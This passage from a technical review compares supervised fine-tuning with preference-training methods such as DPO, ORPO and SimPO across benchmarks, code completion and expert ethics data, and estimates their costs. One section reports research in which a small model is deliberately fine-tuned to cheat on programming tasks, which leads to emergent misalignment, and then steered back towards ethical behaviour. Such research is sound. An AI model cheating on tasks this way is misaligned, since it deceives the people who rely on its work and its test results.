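| SFT on winning answers | KTO | 45.41 | 54.53 | 51.94 | 63.04 |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning on winning answers | None | 48.22 | 52.23 | 51.20 | 62.84 |

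Discriminative Fine-Tuning beats the usual pipeline, SFT on UltraChat followed by DPO, by 5.17 points. Plain SFT on the winning answers beats that pipeline by 4.12 points, so about 80% of the gap doesn't come from the discriminative loss. When both approaches start from the winning answers, DPO is ahead by 0.14 points, which is well within the noise.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the winning answers are better than UltraChat's. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two SFT stages also had different settings. For the UltraChat pipeline, Guo and colleagues used public checkpoints from SimPO's developers, who ran SFT at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They ran their own SFT on the winning answers at a tenth of that rate.

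Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the settings matter a great deal. Their SFT model, trained on UltraChat, averaged 63.26 on the six tests other than IFEval. Guo and colleagues' SFT model, trained on the winning answers, averaged 63.80 on the same six, while the UltraChat pipeline with DPO averaged 60.62. Testing methods may differ between the papers, but training on UltraChat doesn't necessarily lead to low scores. A team that sees a large benefit from replacing its two-stage pipeline should check whether it has also fixed a poor SFT stage.

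In the controlled comparison, applying DPO after SFT on the winning answers added 1.19 points to the average, and two-thirds of that gain came from TruthfulQA. DPO also lowered the IFEval score by two points. Discriminative Fine-Tuning improved both scores, but raised TruthfulQA by less than DPO did.

### The preferences inside UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback contains four answers to each prompt, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. The paired version takes the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the winner and one of the other three as the loser.

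This selection can provide much of the benefit of preference training. Suppose each candidate is good 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the judge always recognises a good answer. The winner is bad only if all four candidates are bad, so it is good $1-0.3^4 \approx 99\%$ of the time. SFT on the winners would therefore train the model towards giving good answers 99% of the time, compared with 70% for SFT on random candidates. The real improvement is smaller because GPT-4, the judge, makes mistakes, but SFT on the winners still teaches the model GPT-4's preferences.

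Discriminative Fine-Tuning therefore matched DPO on benchmarks with about 61,000 of GPT-4's choices in its training data. By the looser reading, this still counts as instruction data only, because the training file has no pairs. The result doesn't show how the method would do on answers that nobody had ranked, such as those from a team whose experts wrote one answer per prompt. Running Discriminative Fine-Tuning on UltraChat with the same settings would have tested this, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a run.

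### Judges prefer the second stage

Preference training has a much larger effect on tests where a model judges open-ended answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues evaluated public checkpoints trained with SFT on UltraChat and then with DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length. Arena-Hard is an earlier version of the benchmark that Chang and colleagues used.

| Base model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
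|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 5.8% | 2.7% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, then DPO | 17.3% | 19.7% | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, then SimPO | 23.5% | 30.3% | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 5.7% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, then DPO | 15.6% | 11.7% | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, then SimPO | 24.1% | 22.6% | 6.5 |

Changing only the SFT stage produces much smaller gains than these. A lower learning rate raised Llama-3-8B's SFT win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.3%, and PoFT's best result was 6.0%.

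These figures probably overstate what preference labels contribute. GPT-4 chose the winners in UltraFeedback, and a later version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, so the models are trained on one judge's preferences and then scored by a closely related judge. The second stage also introduces about 60,000 prompts and answers that the SFT model has never seen, and some of the benefit would appear even if the model only imitated those answers.

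In Guo and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 comparison, the SFT baseline and Discriminative Fine-Tuning were both trained on the UltraFeedback winners, which partly controls for the effect of the new answers. Discriminative Fine-Tuning beat SFT and roughly matched KTO, but scored below DPO and SimPO. Models therefore seem to learn something from the contrast with losing answers that they don't learn from the winning answers alone.

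They point out that DPO's answers were about 9% longer than their model's and SimPO's 37% longer, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. But the benchmark already corrects for length, so length bias can explain the gap only to the extent that the correction is imperfect.

SFT on UltraChat followed by SimPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the comparison, but it averaged 57.86 on the seven benchmarks, five points below Discriminative Fine-Tuning. A team's choice of pipeline could therefore depend on which measure it trusts.

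### Code completion: chosen answers were enough

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* has one of the cleanest comparisons, because SFT, ORPO and DPO all used the same 100,000 examples. In each example, the developer's original code is the correct way to fill a gap, and the rejected completion is a deliberately wrong one generated by a frontier model, so nobody had to judge which was better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models and measured how often their output matched the developer's code exactly.

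| Model and scoring | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, full output | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| 3B, output cut to the correct number of lines | 52.0% | 59.2% | 59.9% | 16.9% |
| 7B, full output | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |
| 7B, output cut to the correct number of lines | 48.8% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 25.8% |

With 1,950 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so ORPO's lead over SFT could be due to chance. DPO left both models far worse than before training.

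At 7B, cutting DPO's output to the right length recovers only 1.6 of the 37.5 points that separate DPO from SFT. These scores don't support the paper's explanation that DPO collapses mainly because it tends to write past the end of the gap.

Another possible explanation is that the two completions in a pair often begin with the same tokens and differ by one name. The shared opening code cancels out of DPO's loss, so the loss does nothing to keep it likely. ORPO's SFT term trains the model on every token of the correct completion, including the shared ones.

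The paper also credits SFT's success to choosing examples with difficult negatives. But the main training set was balanced by programming language and type of error, not filtered for difficulty. In a separate test with sets of 5,000 examples, harder negatives raised accuracy from 32.7% to 37.7%. In an earlier test with about 16,600 examples per set, the difference was less than one percentage point. A simpler explanation for SFT's success is that the developer's code is almost the only right answer, so the demonstration already rules out most alternatives.

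This experiment compares three ways to train on the same data, but it doesn't test DPO as a second stage after SFT. On a test of filling multi-line gaps, SFT cut the 3B model's accuracy from 27.1% to 11.0%, apparently because the model learned to imitate the short training completions. ORPO did slightly worse, at 9.3%, and DPO did better, at 19.5%.

### Expert values: a gain too small to confirm

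*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* studies Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, where the right answer is far less obvious. Seven experts spent about a year producing Arabic and English data that reflect these traditions. They compared answers from three models, kept only prompts where at least one answer was unacceptable, and wrote or edited a better one. This produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs.

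Experts compared the resulting models on 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Second model preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers against the baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| SFT and preference training against SFT alone | 28.0% | 20.9% | 51.1% |

The SFT result is far too large to be chance. The gain from preference training has a p-value of 0.166, so a difference at least this large would arise about one time in six if the two models were equally good. This does not show that the models are equal. The preference-trained model won 53.6% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A test would need about 750 prompts, with one judgement each, to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

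The second stage may also add less here than in the UltraFeedback experiments, because the model had already learned much of the expert judgement in the pairs from the demonstrations. Each pair matches an answer that the experts rejected with one that they then wrote or approved, so the pairs mainly add examples of what to avoid and few new examples of what to write.

### A case where negatives were necessary

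Kolář (2026) reports the opposite result in *Emergent Alignment*. The experiment starts from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly elsewhere. Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B Instruct to cheat on programming tasks while trying to keep its other behaviour ethical.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model checks the answers against a short ethical question based on Asimov's laws of robotics. When it finds an unethical answer, it supplies an ethical alternative, and the two become a preference pair. The loss combines the programming task with DPO on these pairs:

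$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{DPO}}.$$

A larger model then scored the answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment, out of 100. Models trained with the combined loss averaged 91 over five runs, compared with 85 for models trained without protection, and they learned to cheat just as well. Steering with SFT alone, without the unethical answers, did not succeed. Kolář mentions this in one sentence without figures, which gives little indication of how badly SFT did or how many versions were tried.

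Kolář suspects that the misaligned region of the model's weights is small and easy to avoid once training has found it. Another possible reason is that the unethical answers were rare. If a model gives an ethical answer a probability of 99% and an unethical one 1%, SFT on the ethical answer pushes the unethical one's logit down with a strength of 0.01. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ starts with a strength of 0.05, because its push depends on how much training has changed the two answers' relative probabilities, not on how rare the unethical answer is.

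SFT can sometimes correct misbehaviour without negative examples. Kutasov and colleagues reduced unethical actions in Claude Sonnet 4 from 22% to about 1% by training on carefully written answers that explained ethical reasons. No other training data pushed that model towards misconduct, whereas every batch of programming data did in Kolář's experiment.

Kolář's method trains in one stage and needs no human labels, but it still relies on preferences. Qwen3-4B Instruct had already learned its ethics in earlier post-training, and the frozen copy of the model labels the pairs according to those ethics.

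These three cases differ partly because their demonstrations carry different amounts of information about wrong answers. In code completion, one correct line rules out nearly everything else. In the expert dataset, the demonstrations were written to address specific failures of the models. In Kolář's experiment, an ethical answer to an ordinary question contains little information about the misconduct that the model is learning from the programming data.

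### Preparing a model for preference training

Methods that use only demonstrations can also improve the first stage of a two-stage pipeline. Replacing SFT with PoFT before DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.1% to 27.8%, the leaderboard average from 65.18 to 65.88, and the MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 7.04. The AlpacaEval 2 scores varied by two to three points between checkpoints, so PoFT's lead there is uncertain. DPO added about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 in both pipelines.

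Lowering the SFT learning rate takes less compute and has a larger measured effect. Wang, Cheng and colleagues reduced it from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and to $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, and left the second stage unchanged. With DPO as the second stage, the lower rate raised the corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. With SimPO, it raised Llama's win rate from 23.5% to 28.5%.

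Not every score improved. The Arena-Hard score for Mistral with SimPO fell from 22.6% to 14.9%, and both models scored slightly lower on MT-Bench after SimPO. A lower rate is worth trying, but a team should choose the rate by testing the model after the second stage.

An SFT model's score can be a poor guide to its score after DPO. With Mistral, the squared Hellinger loss gave a slightly lower win rate than SFT before DPO (6.5% against 6.7%) but a higher one afterward (23.6% against 21.5%). The same reversal occurred with the Pearson loss. Both losses limit how far the model moves during the first stage, which may give DPO a better starting point.

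The SFT stage may not need to be long either. Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran DPO on checkpoints from different points in SFT and found that 150 steps of SFT were enough for most of the eventual performance. With batches of 128, that is 19,200 examples, less than a tenth of UltraChat. This is a reason for a team with a limited budget to put less work into demonstrations and more into comparisons.

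Merging the two stages is harder than running them in sequence. Wang, Cheng and colleagues tried to optimise the SFT and DPO losses together but report that their attempts failed. A combined loss has worked in ORPO and in Kolář's method, but ORPO uses a different comparison term from DPO, and Kolář gave DPO a small weight and applied it to separate data.

### What recent recipes do

Developers who publish their recipes have generally kept a preference stage. Liquid AI trained LFM2, a family of small open models from 2025, with SFT and then a form of preference optimisation that adjusts for length, and finally merged several versions of the model. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes run DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air*, from 2026, moves preference training to the end, where it helped most with creative writing.

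The position of the preference stage varies because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has replaced much of preference training. Preference data remain useful for what a program can't check, such as tone and creative writing. Google DeepMind found that SFT accounts for most of Gemini's measured safety, which suggests that the preference stage matters less for some other goals.

These recipes are evidence of what well-funded developers find worthwhile, but a small team may not need the same stages, particularly when its SFT answers come from models that were trained with all of them.

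### The cost for 50,000 prompts

The table estimates the resources each approach requires for a team with 50,000 prompts and one demonstration for each. It assumes two epochs of SFT, one epoch of DPO, and the published settings for the other methods. The last column counts an answer every time the model trains on it.

| Approach | New preference labels | Answers to sample | Answers processed in training |
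|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| PoFT | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning, two negatives per step | 0 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| SFT, then SPIN for four rounds | 0 | 200,000 | 1,500,000 |
| SFT, then DPO | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

PoFT also needs three aligned models to score each demonstration once, which adds 150,000 passes without any updates. DPO needs no sampling if the team already has two answers to each prompt.

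Training without preference labels can still take a lot of compute. At the speeds that Chen and colleagues report, four rounds of SPIN take about 290 A100 GPU-hours, including sampling. One epoch of DPO on 50,000 pairs would take about 17 GPU-hours, plus 23 to sample two answers to each prompt. Discriminative Fine-Tuning samples as many answers as SPIN but processes only a fifth as many in training.

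Labeling preferences also takes people's time. If a person needs two minutes to compare two answers, 50,000 comparisons take almost 1,700 hours. A team could instead label 5,000 pairs in about 170 hours, or a month of work for one person. A judge model can label pairs far more cheaply, but the trained model then learns the judge's preferences.

Some teams already have preference pairs without realising it. When an expert rewrites a model's poor answer, the draft and the correction form a pair, as in the Islamic ethics project. Keeping the rejected drafts takes almost no effort and lets the team add a second stage later. The team should check that the experts rejected each draft for its quality, because an edit may only have changed the style or added a missing fact.

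### When to stop and when to continue

One stage is a reasonable choice when each prompt has essentially one right answer, as in code completion, or when the team trusts how the demonstrations were selected. It also makes sense when the main problem is that the model lacks knowledge or the training data lacks a type of request. More demonstrations will address that problem directly, whereas comparisons between two uninformed answers won't.

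Before adding a second stage, a team can sample two answers from its SFT model for each of 200 new prompts and ask its experts to compare them. If the experts call most pairs equal, preference training has little to learn from. If they usually prefer one answer, the model can already produce the better behaviour but doesn't do so reliably, and preference training should help most in that case. The experts should also give their reasons, because a single recurring complaint, such as a long introduction, may need only a few dozen new demonstrations to fix.

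If both answers are usually bad, a comparison can only teach the model to prefer the less bad one. The team should improve the demonstrations first, then repeat the test.

A second stage is also worth adding when the model keeps showing a specific unwanted behaviour despite good demonstrations. The model's own bad answers are useful negatives once someone has confirmed they are bad. A team can start with a few thousand labels, train with DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and monitor whether the preferred answers become less likely. If they do, a loss with an SFT term is safer.

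The team should compare the new model with the SFT model on prompts that weren't used in either training stage, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should keep the SFT model if the new one wins only when its answers are longer, or if it loses on factual accuracy.
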